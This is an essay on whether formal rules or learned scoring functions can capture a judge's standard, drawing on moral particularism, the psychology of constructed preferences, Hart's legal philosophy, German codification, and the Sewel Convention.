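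This argument removes a reason for thinking that there must be a code, but it doesn't prove that there is none. To argue that there is none, McDowell relies on how implausible a code looks to "an unprejudiced eye" and on the exceptions found to every rule people have tried. Those are reasonable grounds for doubting that anyone will write the code, but they have little bearing on a function that nobody has to write.

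McDowell also has a claim about grounds, which doesn't depend on any code's failing. Picture two soldiers who both stay at a dangerous post. One of them weighs the danger against the importance of staying and decides that staying matters more. The other sees that the post must be held, and the danger does not strike him as any reason to leave. On McDowell's reading of Aristotle, only the second soldier is brave, and the first merely has self-control. A points table that subtracts something for danger and adds something for duty would return "stay" in both cases, although it resembles only the first soldier's thinking. (The size of the risk still helps to settle whether courage requires staying at all, so an accurate function would need it as an input either way.)

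### The argument from learning

The main reply to the claim about codes is *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (Jackson, Pettit and Smith 2000). It starts from how our moral verdicts change as we learn non-moral facts. We hear that someone broke a promise, and we think it was wrong. Then we learn that breaking it was the only way to save a life, and we decide it was right. Later we find out that many more people died as a result, and we go back to thinking it was wrong. People learn to use "right" and "wrong" from a limited number of examples like these, then apply the words to new cases, mostly as others do. The paper argues that we couldn't explain how they do this if right actions had nothing in common that could be described without moral words, so there must be a pattern for them to learn.

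The editor example shows how strong this argument is. An editor could mark the 121 possible pairs of ratings "accept" or "reject" in 2^121 (about 2.7 × 10^36) ways. Suppose a successor watches the editor judge 60 of the pairs. If the editor's verdicts followed no pattern, those 60 would give no information about the other 61, and the successor would get about half right by guessing. A successor who gets 58 of the 61 right has almost certainly picked up a pattern.

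The philosophers who resist this argument are called particularists, and the best known is Jonathan Dancy. He holds that any feature of an action can count in its favour in one situation and against it in another. *Jonathan Dancy's particularism* gives some of his examples. Returning something you borrowed is usually good, but returning it to a thief is wrong once you know it was stolen. Telling the truth is generally good, but telling a Gestapo agent even the correct time would be regrettable.

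These examples count against simple rules, but they don't defeat the argument from learning. "Return what you borrow unless it was stolen" is still a pattern, and a function can let the effect of one input depend on another. Particularists need the further claim that moral concepts are shapeless, meaning that the actions a concept correctly applies to share no feature describable in purely natural terms. The actions may resemble one another, but only to someone who understands the moral point of grouping them. Tsu defends this claim in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (2013) and concludes that Jackson, Pettit and Smith have no compelling argument against it. Väyrynen argues in *Shapelessness in Context* that general factors, which have nothing in particular to do with evaluation, can explain why evaluative concepts look shapeless. If so, particularists cannot treat shapelessness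 as a special mark of morality.

McDowell had already addressed the learning problem. A pupil sees a few instances, with some talk about why each was the thing to do, and can then go on to new cases alone. Supposing that the pupil extracts a universal formula from those instances explains nothing, because guessing the right formula would be at least as remarkable as going on correctly. McDowell prefers to say that this kind of teaching can change what people who share a nature and a way of life see as similar.

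Both sides seem to have a point. The successor has seen 60 verdicts, and 2^61 complete tables agree with all of them, so it can't choose a table from the verdicts alone. It chooses one by finding some stories more alike than others, and does well because the editor finds the same stories alike. So Jackson, Pettit and Smith are right that the editor's verdicts have a structure that people can learn. But a learner with a different sense of similarity might not notice that structure, and perhaps no one could write it down.

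### Functions that nobody can state

A function, in the mathematical sense, only has to assign a verdict to each case, so a printed list of the 121 pairs with a verdict beside each one is a function. A statable rule is something a person can put into words, remember and apply to a new case. Rules A and B are both functions and statable rules, but most functions are not statable. Descriptions of up to 100 binary digits could cover fewer than one in a million of the possible lists. A judge's function could be far from random and still be too complicated for anyone to put into words.

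Trained models compute functions of this kind. *The Rise of Particulars* observes that they often retain more of the complex patterns in their training data than a human mind can grasp, and compares this with the ethics of care, in which one responds to the needs of particular people instead of applying general moral frameworks. Similarly, the fuller model that Spangher and colleagues trained picked up what stated criteria missed. McDowell could therefore be right that nobody can codify a good judge's outlook, and a function could still return all the judge's verdicts.

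In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics*, Seth Lazar argues that nobody could write a list of rules covering everything an AI agent might face, just as nobody could write one for people. Lazar also argues that current language models are probably better at moral reasoning than the median human. Lazar's group does not measure this by agreement with an answer key, because it assumes that reasonable people disagree about deep moral questions. If that assessment of the models is right, learned functions can already do much of what Aristotle wanted from an equitable judge, who has to handle cases that no lawmaker foresaw.

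Others expect models to fail for a more fundamental reason than the lack of explicit rules. Queloz (2025) argues that a language model depends on truths fitting together systematically to work out some from others. Where values conflict, the truths may not fit together this way, in which case we should rely less on models to deliberate for us. This is a claim about accuracy, so a good enough record by models on hard moral cases would count against it.

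Groff and Symons (2023), in *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue*, hold that practical wisdom, Aristotle's *phronesis*, is based on neither rules nor generalisation, which excludes both machine learning and hand-written code. They treat this as true by definition, so no record of accurate verdicts could count against it. Their argument therefore limits what they would call wisdom, but gives no reason to expect any particular verdict to be wrong.

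The puzzle about plus and quus also arises in practice with learned models. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, report that models trained on sums with up to a certain number of digits were nearly perfect within that range but failed on longer sums, although the rule for addition is the same. A model can agree with us on every case we tested and still have learned something else, much as rules A and B agree until a story is rated 10 and 3.

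That result is also about accuracy, but Barman and colleagues make another point that would apply even to a perfectly accurate model. A speaker is subject to an ongoing practice of correction, whereas a model is tested against a benchmark, which they call "a frozen record of judgments about fixed cases". They admit that the practice determines only which answers are correct, not what ability produces them.

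### Right verdicts without the right reasons

The complaint about grounds appears most clearly in a debate about weapons. *Should We Stop Killer Robots* (2015) discusses a paper by Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser, who think most objections to autonomous weapons depend on shortcomings that engineers might fix. They want an objection that would still hold if the weapons behaved better than soldiers. They imagine a racist who joins a just war because he hates the enemy's ethnic group. He obeys the laws of war and kills only people he is permitted to kill. Most of us would still think something was badly wrong with sending him. They argue that an autonomous weapon would also kill without acting for the right reasons.

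A defender of the simple view can answer that this concerns only the soldier. The standard for a legitimate target is the same whoever applies it, and he met it every time. This answer seems right for the magazine, whose standard applies only to stories. If a faithful rule replaced the editor, the magazine would still have the same standard, even though it had lost a judge.

Standards for people are harder, because a person's reasons can be part of what is being judged. A doctor deciding whether a trainee is ready to work alone wants someone who notices a problem and knows why it matters. A trainee who gave the right answers only because a friend was reading them out through an earpiece would not be ready. A function that used only the answers would pass this trainee, and the simple view can explain that failure as inaccuracy. A better function might detect the earpiece and match the doctor's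 verdict on every possible trainee. It would then apply the doctor's standard correctly, even if nothing in it amounted to judging. But a trainee who fails will want to know why. The doctor can usually give at least part of an answer, and can change her mind if the trainee shows her that she missed something. If the function was learned and nobody can put it into words, the hospital may have no reason to give.

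## The view that there was no settled standard to capture

McDowell and his critics disagree about whether a good judge's verdicts follow a pattern that anyone could state, but both sides assume that the verdicts already exist. Some psychologists think that on many questions people have no answer until someone asks. If the magazine's editor has no view about a story with beautiful prose and little originality, asking for one (psychologists call this eliciting it) may create the view the publisher hoped to record. Until the editor forms a view, there is nothing for a score of that story to match.

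The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff opens *Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?* (1991) with two questions from real surveys. In one, people say whether they are very happy, pretty happy or not too happy these days. In the other, they think of the last time in the past month that they got tired easily, and say what they would have paid to get rid of the tiredness immediately, on that occasion only. Most people have some idea how happy they are, but few can ever have put a price on a spell of tiredness before being asked.

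Fischhoff arranges researchers' assumptions about such questions along a range. At one end, researchers assume that people have articulated values, meaning that they already have a definite answer to whatever they are asked. At the other end, researchers assume that people have only basic values, such as wanting to be healthy and not to waste money, and must work out an answer to each unfamiliar question from those. In between, they assume that people have settled answers to some questions but not others. Researchers who wrongly assume articulated values will read too much into people's responses, while those who wrongly assume only basic values will read too little.

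For unfamiliar questions, Fischhoff leans towards the view that people have no settled standard to capture. Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2006) write in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values* that people "cannot know what they want in all possible situations" ("labile" means easily changed). In a handbook chapter, Fischhoff (2006) divides answering into four steps. Someone specifies the question, and the respondent then understands its terms, works out a value for that question from more basic values, and expresses that value publicly. The respondent has no specific value to misreport until the last step.

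The editor could be at both ends of the range. After years of reading stories rated 7 and 6, the editor has an articulated verdict on them. On the story rated 10 and 3, the editor may have only the basic values that prose matters and that a story should be new, which aren't enough to determine how much of one makes up for a lack of the other. This differs from open texture because the psychologists' claim is about what one person has in mind, not what a shared concept leaves undecided.

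### Two ways of asking about the same bets

The best evidence for this view comes from experiments in which people give different answers to the same question when it is asked in two ways. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic ran one on the floor of the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995) gives a typical pair of bets, with chips worth 25 cents each.

| Bet | Possible win | Possible loss | Average result |
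|---|---|---|---|
| P bet | 11/12 chance of 12 chips | 1/12 chance of 24 chips | (11 × 12 − 1 × 24) / 12 = 9 chips |
| $ bet | 2/12 chance of 79 chips | 10/12 chance of 5 chips | (2 × 79 − 10 × 5) / 12 = 9 chips |

Each gambler first chose between the bets and later named the lowest price they would accept for each one. They chose the two bets about equally often but set a higher price on the $ bet about 88 per cent of the time. Even among those who had chosen the P bet, 87 per cent wanted more money for the $ bet, a pattern psychologists call a preference reversal.

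Reversed preferences can lose people money. Suppose a gambler prefers the P bet but values it at 8 chips and the $ bet at 12, and is willing to trade at those prices. The experimenter sells him the $ bet for 12 chips, lets him swap it for the P bet and buys the P bet back for 8. The gambler is now 4 chips poorer and has no bet, and the cycle can be repeated. Lichtenstein and Slovic showed that they could take money this way from people who stuck to their reversed preferences, without anyone playing a bet.

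The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding. They listed thirteen criticisms and possible flaws, including that the experimenters were psychologists, which might have made the participants behave oddly. The reversals persisted even when Grether and Plott offered special incentives, let participants say they had no preference, and had economists run the sessions.

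Slovic's explanation is that people price bets and choose between them in different ways. To set a price, they start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, usually not far enough. When they choose, they focus more on the chance of winning. A price and a cash prize are both amounts of money, so asking for a price makes the prize more prominent. To test this, Slovic and two colleagues replaced the cash in some bets with prizes such as a dinner for two or a week's pass to the local cinemas. Reversals fell from 41 per cent to 24 per cent, so the match between prices and prizes seems to explain a good part, but not all, of the effect.

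Slovic describes a similar effect in a question about road safety, which is a less artificial case than the bets. Asked to choose between two programmes, 67 per cent of people chose the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled in the figure that would make the two equally attractive. Only 4 per cent of their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives. When people choose, they seem to give extra weight to whatever they consider most important.

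A publisher trying to find the editor's rule could run into the same problem. Suppose the publisher asks how good the prose would have to be to rescue a story rated 3 for originality, and the editor says 9. That fits rule A, because 9 and 3 average 6. Under rule B the prose would need a 12, which is off the scale. Now suppose the publisher has room for only one more story and asks the editor to choose between the one rated 10 for prose and 3 for originality and a competent one rated 6 for both. If originality matters most to the editor, the road-safety result suggests that the editor may well pick the competent story. That fits rule B, which scores the two stories at 5.48 and 6, whereas rule A scores them at 6.5 and 6.

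The rule will agree with the editor's reply whichever question the publisher asks. The publisher could then report perfect accuracy on a case the editor had no verdict on that morning, even though asking the question may have produced the verdict that the rule matches.

### A stable order without a stable scale

People can give unstable answers about one thing while being quite consistent about another. Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1979), in *Images of disaster*, asked people how serious a death from each of 34 causes was for society. One group compared each death with a standard loss of $1,000,000, and another with a standard loss of $10,000. Both groups stated how many times greater or smaller the death was than the standard.

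The two groups gave almost the same multipliers, according to Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1992), in *Valuing Environmental Resources*. If people had carried around a rough money value for each kind of death, the second group's multipliers should have been a hundred times larger. The average multiplier for a death caused by alcohol was 0.91 in the first group and 0.89 in the second, implying losses of $910,000 and $8,900. Across all 34 causes, the two groups' averages correlated at 0.94. Deaths from smoking and alcohol came at the bottom, and deaths from pesticides and nuclear accidents at the top.

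The respondents therefore had a stable ordering of the deaths, and a fairly stable idea of how many times worse one was than another, but no stable money scale. Gregory and colleagues admit that other explanations are possible. Respondents may have taken a multiplier of 1 to mean "about as bad as usual" and ignored the dollar figure, but even then, nobody should treat $910,000 as their valuation. *Economic preferences or attitude expressions?* (1999) describes a similar pattern in people's dollar responses to public issues. These responses correlate highly with other measures of how attractive people find something, but vary much more than those measures do.

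The editor might likewise be able to rank this month's stories reliably without having any fixed idea of what deserves a 6. A rule could then reproduce the ranking accurately, but there would be no settled standard for its cut-off to match. Editors may not notice the lack of a standard, because the number of pages in an issue usually determines how many stories they can publish.

The story rated 10 and 3 is harder to place, because even ranking it requires weighing one quality against another. The 1979 respondents, by contrast, compared deaths on a single quality, seriousness. Walasek and Brown (2023) argue that people have no general psychological scale for valuing every option or every attribute of an option. If they are right, the editor may be sure that 8 and 7 beats 7 and 6 but have no idea where 10 and 3 belongs. Asking the editor more carefully how much weight to give prose and originality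 would not help if the editor has no such weighting.

### Building a value instead of finding it

Gregory and colleagues were writing about the practical problem of valuing damage to natural resources, for which American law makes polluters pay. In 1989 a federal appeals court gave equal standing to surveys of what people say they value and evidence from what they do. Economists therefore asked people what they would pay for a cleaner lake or a protected forest. The replies could be strange; Toronto residents, for example, were willing to pay almost as much to maintain fishing in a small area of Ontario as in all the province's lakes.

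Defenders of the surveys hoped more careful questions would fix this. Gregory and colleagues thought the money values didn't exist until the survey created them. They wanted survey designers to work less like archaeologists, who uncover something already in the ground, and more like architects, who help people build a value they can defend.

An architect's plan cannot be inaccurate about a building that doesn't exist yet, though it can still be a bad plan. Gregory and colleagues proposed five criteria for telling a good way of building values from a bad one:

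- It deals with all the different things people care about, such as a lake's scenery, its wildlife and the jobs that depend on it.
- It leads few people to refuse to answer.
- It can exclude considerations that are irrelevant to the purpose, such as how much people detest the company that caused a spill.
- It takes the facts from experts and the values from the people affected, so that nobody needs to understand lake chemistry to say what matters.
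- It asks the right question. If a factory has polluted a lake, the question is how much the loss is worth, not how much local people would pay to avoid it.

None of these criteria requires the result to match a value people already had. They are also quite demanding, and a survey could fail all five while getting the same average answer every year.

Gregory and colleagues recommend a method that is itself a scoring function. Small groups of stakeholders list what they value about the lake, rate the possible outcomes on each item from 0 to 100, and weight each item. The analyst checks that their answers are consistent. If they say that one change matters twice as much as a second, and the second four times as much as a third, they should agree that the first matters eight times as much as the third.

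The analyst also asks whether the value of one item depends on the level of another. For example, the analyst would ask the editor whether an extra point for prose counts as much in an unoriginal story as in an original one. Under rule A it always does. Under rule B, raising the prose rating from 9 to 10 adds 0.28 to the score of a story with a 3 for originality, and 0.46 to the score of one with an 8. An editor who had never thought about this would now have to, and the answer would help to decide between the rules. Gregory and colleagues accept that their method, like every other, affects the values it elicits. They prefer it partly because it leaves a record that others can examine.

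Bernard Roy, a French researcher who developed methods for helping organisations make decisions, came to a similar position. *Decision science or decision-aid science?* (1993) distinguishes three approaches. An analyst can describe preferences that exist independently of the analyst, start from axioms and prescribe what a rational person should do, or build preferences with the people who have to decide. Roy argues that the people involved in a decision help to create what the analyst would like to describe as an external fact. He thinks that a true science of decisions would have to be descriptive, and that the assumptions it needs have proved unusable in practice.

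Roy instead proposes that the analyst treat a model as a working hypothesis and use it to make recommendations. In a lecture on Roy's work, Salvatore Greco compares models to keys that may or may not open a lock. On this approach, the publisher would show the editor the results of applying rule B to a range of stories, see whether this helped the editor decide, and change the rule if it didn't.

This view still needs a way to tell a well-built preference from an arbitrary one. Meinard and Tsoukiàs (2017), in *On the rationality of Decision Aiding processes*, borrow one from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. People make a decision more rational by examining and changing it so that they can better answer criticism about facts, norms or sincerity. If the editor decides to publish the story rated 10 and 3, a colleague might object that its plot comes straight from another writer's novel, that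 the magazine has promised its readers new kinds of fiction, or that the editor only likes it because the author is a friend. An editor who can answer all three objections has a better verdict than one who can't, even if no earlier verdict existed for it to match.

Even an orderly process can lead people to express views they did not already hold. *Knowing What You Want* (1988) warns that questions may hint at a "correct" answer, or suggest that people's opinions are clearer and more coherent than they are. Slovic cites the philosopher Douglas MacLean on a related problem in medicine. If patients form their preferences while a doctor explains the options, the doctor helps construct those preferences and must do so without dominating the patient. A publisher who already favours rule A and interviews the editor about unusual stories has the same kind of influence.

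### The case for discovered preferences

Baron (1997), in *Biases in the quantitative measurement of values for public decisions*, reviews many of the same anomalies but concludes that people do have ultimate standards and often lack the information to apply them. Someone may already value the lives of wild animals but not know what an oil spill does to sea otters, and so have to construct a guess on the spot about what preventing a spill is worth. Baron argues that researchers might be able to measure such values with enough time and information, and can try to reduce the error in the meantime.

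This view is closer to Fischhoff's than it looks. On both views, people reason from basic values to specific ones, and Fischhoff and colleagues also write of people "learning what they want". The views differ over whether basic values and the facts are enough to determine an answer. They might be enough in the sea otter case, but the editor already knows everything about the story, so missing information cannot fully explain the editor's difficulty.

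Nobody in this debate thinks that people make up all their preferences on the spot. Gregory and colleagues accept that market prices represent people's preferences fairly easily for groceries, less easily for cars and homes, and hardly at all for wilderness. They also note that surveys roughly match market values where a market exists. The editor's judgments of stories rated 7 and 6 are settled in the way preferences for groceries are. A scoring function can be right or wrong about those stories, even if the editor has no settled judgment of other stories for it to match.

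Some economists go further and argue that experience can extend this stability to unfamiliar choices. Slovic reports that two later teams eliminated preference reversals in market settings with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Plott, who had failed to do so with Grether, later proposed the "discovered preference hypothesis". On this account, people have consistent preferences but need practice and incentives to discover them, so the anomalies are mistakes due to inexperience.

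Some evidence also suggests that people's first answers leave out things they care about. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) asked people to list their objectives for important decisions. In three studies, participants left out nearly half of the objectives they later identified as personally relevant, and they considered these almost as important as the ones they had listed. Someone who thinks preferences are discovered would say the participants had held those objectives all along. But a person may also adopt a sensible objective on seeing it in a list, and either experience would feel like recognition.

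The market experiments have a similar weakness. A gambler who keeps losing 4 chips can stop the losses by asking less for the riskier $ bet, or by choosing it over the P bet. Either change makes him consistent and ends the penalty, even if the other would better reflect what he wanted. Slovic reports that nearly two-thirds of reversals in one experiment came from people overpricing the $ bet, meaning that they set a price on it but preferred that amount in cash to the bet itself. He adds that "overpricing" describes only the direction of the mismatch, and doesn't imply that the choice was the true preference and the price the mistake. The penalties show that people can become consistent under pressure, but not that they had a consistent preference beforehand.

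Better evidence would come from giving people experience in different ways and seeing whether they end up with the same preferences. Suppose the editor spends a year reading stories rated about 10 and 3. If Plott is right, the editor will gradually settle on a verdict implicit from the start, so one of the two rules is already wrong about these stories, though nobody can tell which. If Slovic is right, the verdict may depend on which stories come first. One dazzling example could win the editor over to the whole type, and three tedious ones in a row could put the editor off it. Simon et al. (2007) note that people's preferences change while they are making a decision.

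The magazine could try this with two assistants the editor has trained. They would read the same unusual stories in opposite orders, without talking to each other. If they reached the same verdicts, the editor's practice probably contained an answer the editor had not yet given. If their verdicts differed and they still disagreed after hearing each other's reasons, it would be hard to say which verdict a rule should match.

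In the meantime, the publisher could send the editor any story for which the two rules give different results, instead of relying on either rule. If preferences are discovered, this gives the editor the experience needed to discover them, and if they are constructed, someone who has read the stories constructs them.

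## The view that writing a standard down makes a new one

Suppose the editor does have a settled verdict on every story, and rule B matches all of them. Some people think that adopting the rule would still give the magazine a new standard, because the rule would now settle disagreements instead of the editor. When two of the magazine's readers disagreed about a story last year, they took it to the editor. This year they work out the score and get the verdict the editor would have given.

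The difference matters once the editor's taste changes. A rule that is accurate on all possible cases matches how the editor judges now. In five years the editor may have tired of polished prose and begun rejecting stories rated 8 for prose and 5 for originality. Without the rule, the magazine's standard would have changed too, perhaps without anyone noticing. Under the rule, the magazine still accepts such a story, which scores 6.32, and the editor's new opinion is at most a reason to amend the rule. Two magazines could therefore accept exactly the same stories this year and still have different standards.

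A defender of the simple view could answer that the standard was just the editor's present set of verdicts, so a change of taste would produce a second standard anyway. But people don't usually count a changed standard as a new one. They say, for example, that a magazine's taste has developed over sixty years.

### What Hart thought was the crucial step

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described what changes when a group starts to rely on a text. In *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), he imagines a small community that lives by unwritten rules about violence, theft and deception. If its members disagree about what a rule requires, they have no authoritative text or official to consult. They also can't change rules deliberately, because new rules form only as habits slowly become obligations, and old ones disappear only as people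 stop objecting to breaches. Disputes about whether someone has broken a rule may never end.

The community can fix these defects with what Hart calls secondary rules, or rules about other rules. One might be that a list carved on a monument settles what the rules are. Hart accepts that a community may write its rules down first and only later treat the writing as authoritative. He thinks the writing is very important, but that the crucial step is people accepting it as the proper way to resolve doubts. Even if the list repeated exactly what everyone already believed, the community would have gained a way to end arguments about its rules. If it also decides who may alter the list, it can change a rule quickly.

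On this account, the magazine makes a new standard when its staff start to treat rule B as the way to resolve doubts. In effect, they have adopted a further rule, "If in doubt, work out the score", which is not part of the formula.

### A final scorer and "scorer's discretion"

As with Searle's umpire, making someone's rulings final can leave the old standard in place. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a later chapter of the same book, Hart describes a game in which the players first keep score themselves, usually agreeing, and then appoint a scorer whose rulings are final. The players' own opinions of the score then no longer affect the result, and in that sense the score is what the scorer says it is. But the scoring rule has not changed, and the scorer has a duty to apply it. A scorer who records a run when the batsman never moved has made a mistake, even though the run counts.

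Hart contrasts an ordinary game with one he calls "scorer's discretion", in which the only scoring rule is that the score is whatever the scorer chooses. People might enjoy it if the scorer were fairly consistent. But this scorer could never be wrong, and the players could only predict the rulings. In the ordinary game, a player who says "That was a run" is applying the scoring rule unofficially, just as the scorer applies it officially.

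Hart was arguing against lawyers who said the law is whatever the courts say it is. *Hart on Judicial Discretion* points out that he never denied judges have some discretion. He held that it falls short of scorer's discretion, because legal rules have a core of settled meaning that judges are not free to ignore.

An official scoring function could resemble either game. If the magazine treats rule B's score as final but admits that it can be wrong, the rule is like the ordinary scorer. If the publisher has announced that a good story simply is one that scores at least 6, the magazine is closer to playing scorer's discretion, though the formula leaves nobody any discretion. The formula has replaced the scoring rule, but the magazine still has to apply it and can make mistakes. A writer who knows her two ratings can work out the score herself and catch an arithmetical error.

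A trained model whose function nobody can state would come closer to scorer's discretion. Writers could only predict its verdicts, and if the publisher made those verdicts the standard, no one could show that one was wrong.

If the rule and the editor always agree, the two arrangements are hard to tell apart, because no error ever occurs that would show the difference. Hart's test looks at how people respond to deviations. Judges have a rule if most of them would criticise a ruling that broke it, even when nobody could undo the ruling. The publisher could apply this test without waiting for an error, by asking the staff what they would say if rule B rejected a story they all loved. But Hart also thinks that such standards exist only as long as people accept and use them. If nobody at the magazine consults anything except the score for ten years, there may be no other standard left by which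 a score could be wrong.

### A code for Germany

In 1814, soon after Napoleon's defeat, German lawyers argued about writing down a whole body of law. Stern (1914), in *Thibaut und Savigny*, reprinted the two pamphlets that began the argument. Anton Friedrich Justus Thibaut, a law professor at Heidelberg, wrote the first. He called native German law an endless jumble of conflicting provisions, with so many gaps that courts had to fall back on Roman and canon law. Even the Roman texts survived in many different readings. He wanted the country's best jurists to write a single code for all of Germany, and thought they could finish it in two to four years.

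Friedrich Carl von Savigny replied that law grows as a language does. It begins in custom and popular belief, jurists later develop it on the people's behalf, and it keeps changing. A code fixes the law as jurists understand it at one moment. Savigny wrote that nobody could know how much future improvement his generation would prevent by making its present faults permanent. He also expected the older sources of law to keep influencing the courts, unacknowledged, after a code had officially replaced them.

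Part of his case is the familiar complaint about accuracy. He thought German legal scholars did not yet understand their law well enough to state it, and he used the French civil code of 1804 to show what could go wrong. Much of the code was existing law, but some of it was Roman and some came from French customs, so about half of that law was new to each region. The drafters had also blurred distinctions that used to be clear. In Roman law, a marriage that lacked a required condition was no marriage, and anyone could say so at any time. The French code allowed people to challenge a marriage that lacked the proper form, and implied that some of these marriages would stand, without specifying which. Portalis, one of the drafters, thought such a marriage was void, while Maleville, another drafter, concluded that it was up to the judge.

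Savigny's argument about growth applies even if the code is perfectly accurate. It is the same as the point about the editor's taste in five years' time. Hart called unwritten rules static because nobody can change them on purpose, whereas Savigny worried that written rules no longer change on their own. Both can be right, because a code makes deliberate change easier and unnoticed change harder. The law will therefore develop differently even if it starts from the same place.

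Savigny accepted that legislation could settle particular controversies and record old customs, but he objected to a text that would replace practice as the source of law. Thibaut would hardly have denied that a code makes new law, since he wanted to get rid of much of the old. Germany adopted a civil code in 1896, and Stern thinks its success refutes Savigny's case against codes in general. But a successful code can still be a different standard from the one it replaced.

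### A convention in an Act of Parliament

A German code would have changed much of the law's content, so the dispute can't show whether the form of a standard matters by itself. The Sewel Convention is a better test, because the British Parliament put it into a statute in almost the same words politicians already used.

A constitutional convention is a rule that politicians treat as binding but that courts do not enforce. In July 1998, while Parliament was setting up the Scottish Parliament, the minister Lord Sewel told the House of Lords that he expected a new convention to develop. Westminster would keep its power to make any law for Scotland, but it "would not normally legislate with regard to devolved matters", those on which the Scottish Parliament can make laws, without that parliament's consent. The governments included the convention in a 2001 memorandum, which stated that the memorandum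 created no legal obligations. In 2014 a commission on Scottish devolution agreed to put the convention in statute. Two years later, Parliament added a subsection to the Scotland Act 1998 that begins "But it is recognised that" and then repeats Lord Sewel's wording, with "will" in place of "would".

In *Miller* (2017), a case about who could start Britain's withdrawal from the European Union, the UK Supreme Court considered what writing the Sewel convention into statute had changed. It ruled that the government needed an Act of Parliament, and then had to decide whether the convention gave the devolved legislatures a legal right to withhold consent to that Act.

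The judges first explained why courts had always refused to enforce conventions. A convention depends on politicians accepting it, and the penalty for breaking it is political. They wrote that judges are "neither the parents nor the guardians of political conventions; they are merely observers". A court may recognise that a convention exists to help decide a legal question, but it can't rule on what the convention covers. The Bill of Rights also bars courts from questioning proceedings in Parliament, which gave the judges another reason not to intervene.

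The Supreme Court then held that the new subsection had not turned the convention into a legal rule. Parliament had chosen the words "it is recognised" and "will not normally", and the judges would have expected different words if Parliament had wanted courts to apply the rule. The same Act declares the Scottish Parliament a permanent part of the constitution, and the court took this as support for its view that Parliament's purpose was to entrench the convention "as a convention". The devolved legislatures therefore had no legal veto.

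Parliament had put the standard into the most authoritative kind of text it can produce, and politicians still settled disputes about it. If the judges were right, people can write a standard down, and even enact it, without changing who makes the final decision in such disputes.

### What the critics say

Crummey and Velasco Ibarra, in *Statutory Conventions*, accept the result but not the reasoning. They argue that the judges unwittingly invented a new kind of norm, an enacted provision with no legal force. They think courts should presume that whatever Parliament enacts is law, and that repeating an old convention does not rebut that presumption. Governments used to lay treaties before Parliament under a convention called the Ponsonby Rule. An Act of 2010 made this a statutory requirement, and few people would say that the requirement has no legal force because it copies a convention.

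Crummey and Velasco Ibarra also distinguish being law from being enforceable in court. In 1884, judges refused to help Charles Bradlaugh, an atheist MP whom the House of Commons had excluded in a dispute over the oath that an Act required. They left it to the Commons to apply the Act, but never suggested that it wasn't law. Bradlaugh could therefore tell his voters that his exclusion was illegal, not just improper. If the Sewel subsection were law in this sense, the Scottish government could likewise accuse Westminster of acting illegally, even though no court would act on the complaint.

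*Too Conventional*, a blog post on the judgment, argues that there was never much difference between laws and conventions, and that courts should ask only whether a rule is suitable for judges to apply. It also points out that the Sewel Convention had an authoritative wording from the start. Lord Sewel's sentence came before the practice, so the 2016 Act gave an existing text a new status rather than putting an unwritten practice into words for the first time. This limits what the case can show about tacit standards. By 2016, the practice had also expanded beyond the sentence to include the Scottish Parliament's consent to bills that changed its own powers, but the subsection does not mention these bills.

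Mullen (2017), in *The Brexit Case and Constitutional Conventions*, concludes that the subsection made no legal difference. He also shows that courts had previously been willing to say more about unenacted conventions. In the 1970s, the High Court heard evidence about the scope of cabinet ministers' collective responsibility before deciding whether a former minister's diaries could be confidential. In 2012, a tribunal considered the convention that the heir to the throne should be instructed in the business of government, and ruled that it did not cover letters in which Prince Charles lobbied ministers.

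The judgment does describe one change, however. The judges said that Parliament was "effectively declaring" the convention to be a permanent feature of devolution, which Lord Sewel had not said. By their own account, a convention lasts only as long as politicians accept it. This one could have faded away after a few decades without anyone breaking a promise, but politicians who let it fade now would be going back on a declaration. The change is only political, since Parliament can repeal the subsection, and Mullen notes that the convention is legally no more secure than before. But it is the kind of change this view predicts, because the declaration alters what would count as breaking with the practice, even if every verdict about particular bills stays the same.

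The declaration has not restrained Westminster much. In 2018, Parliament passed the European Union (Withdrawal) Act although the Scottish Parliament had refused consent. In 2020, it passed the Act implementing the withdrawal agreement although all three devolved legislatures had refused. Ministers argued that leaving the EU was not a normal situation. Mullen had anticipated this argument and pointed out that no independent body could judge it, so in Hart's terms one of the players is also the final scorer. In 2022, a Labour Party commission led by Gordon Brown proposed making the convention legally binding and explicitly extending it to changes in the devolved legislatures' powers. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised only a new memorandum.

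### Describing a convention that people dispute

Parliament at least had an agreed sentence to enact. When people disagree about whether a convention exists, even describing it can mean taking sides. The British government faced this problem with the Cabinet Manual (2011), a guide to how government works, which it presented as a record of existing rules, not a source of new ones.

One difficult topic was what a prime minister should do when an election leaves no party with a majority. After the election of May 2010, Gordon Brown stayed in office for five days while the parties negotiated. Some people accused him of clinging to power, while others thought he had a duty to stay until it was clear who should replace him. The Manual says that recent prime ministers had waited until this was clear before resigning, but that it remains to be seen whether people will come to regard these examples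 as having established a convention.

This wording is careful but not neutral, because the question was unsettled and whatever the officials wrote could influence how practice settled it. Someone who thought in 2011 that the duty already existed would have found the question left open in the government's own guide. If the Manual had stated the duty outright, the next prime minister who wanted to stay could have quoted it, and if it had omitted the topic, one who wanted to leave early would have found it easier to do so.

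### Whether the text or its enactment makes the difference

Hart's distinction between writing a rule down and treating the writing as authoritative suggests an objection. If a standard's authority comes from enactment, formalising a judgment does not by itself create a new standard. A psychologist who fits a formula to the editor's verdicts and leaves it in a drawer has not changed the magazine's standard. That happens only if someone decides that the formula settles disputes. A publisher could make a similar decision without any formula, by appointing a new editor and announcing that this editor's word is final. When the US Supreme Court made the country's sentencing guidelines advisory, the guidelines kept their table of punishments, so the table alone cannot have bound judges.

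The objection is right about where authority comes from, but people tend to start treating a text as authoritative once they have one. Looking up a score is quicker than waiting for an editor. A rejected writer can also demand to know why the magazine departed from its published rule, which nobody could do with an unwritten taste.

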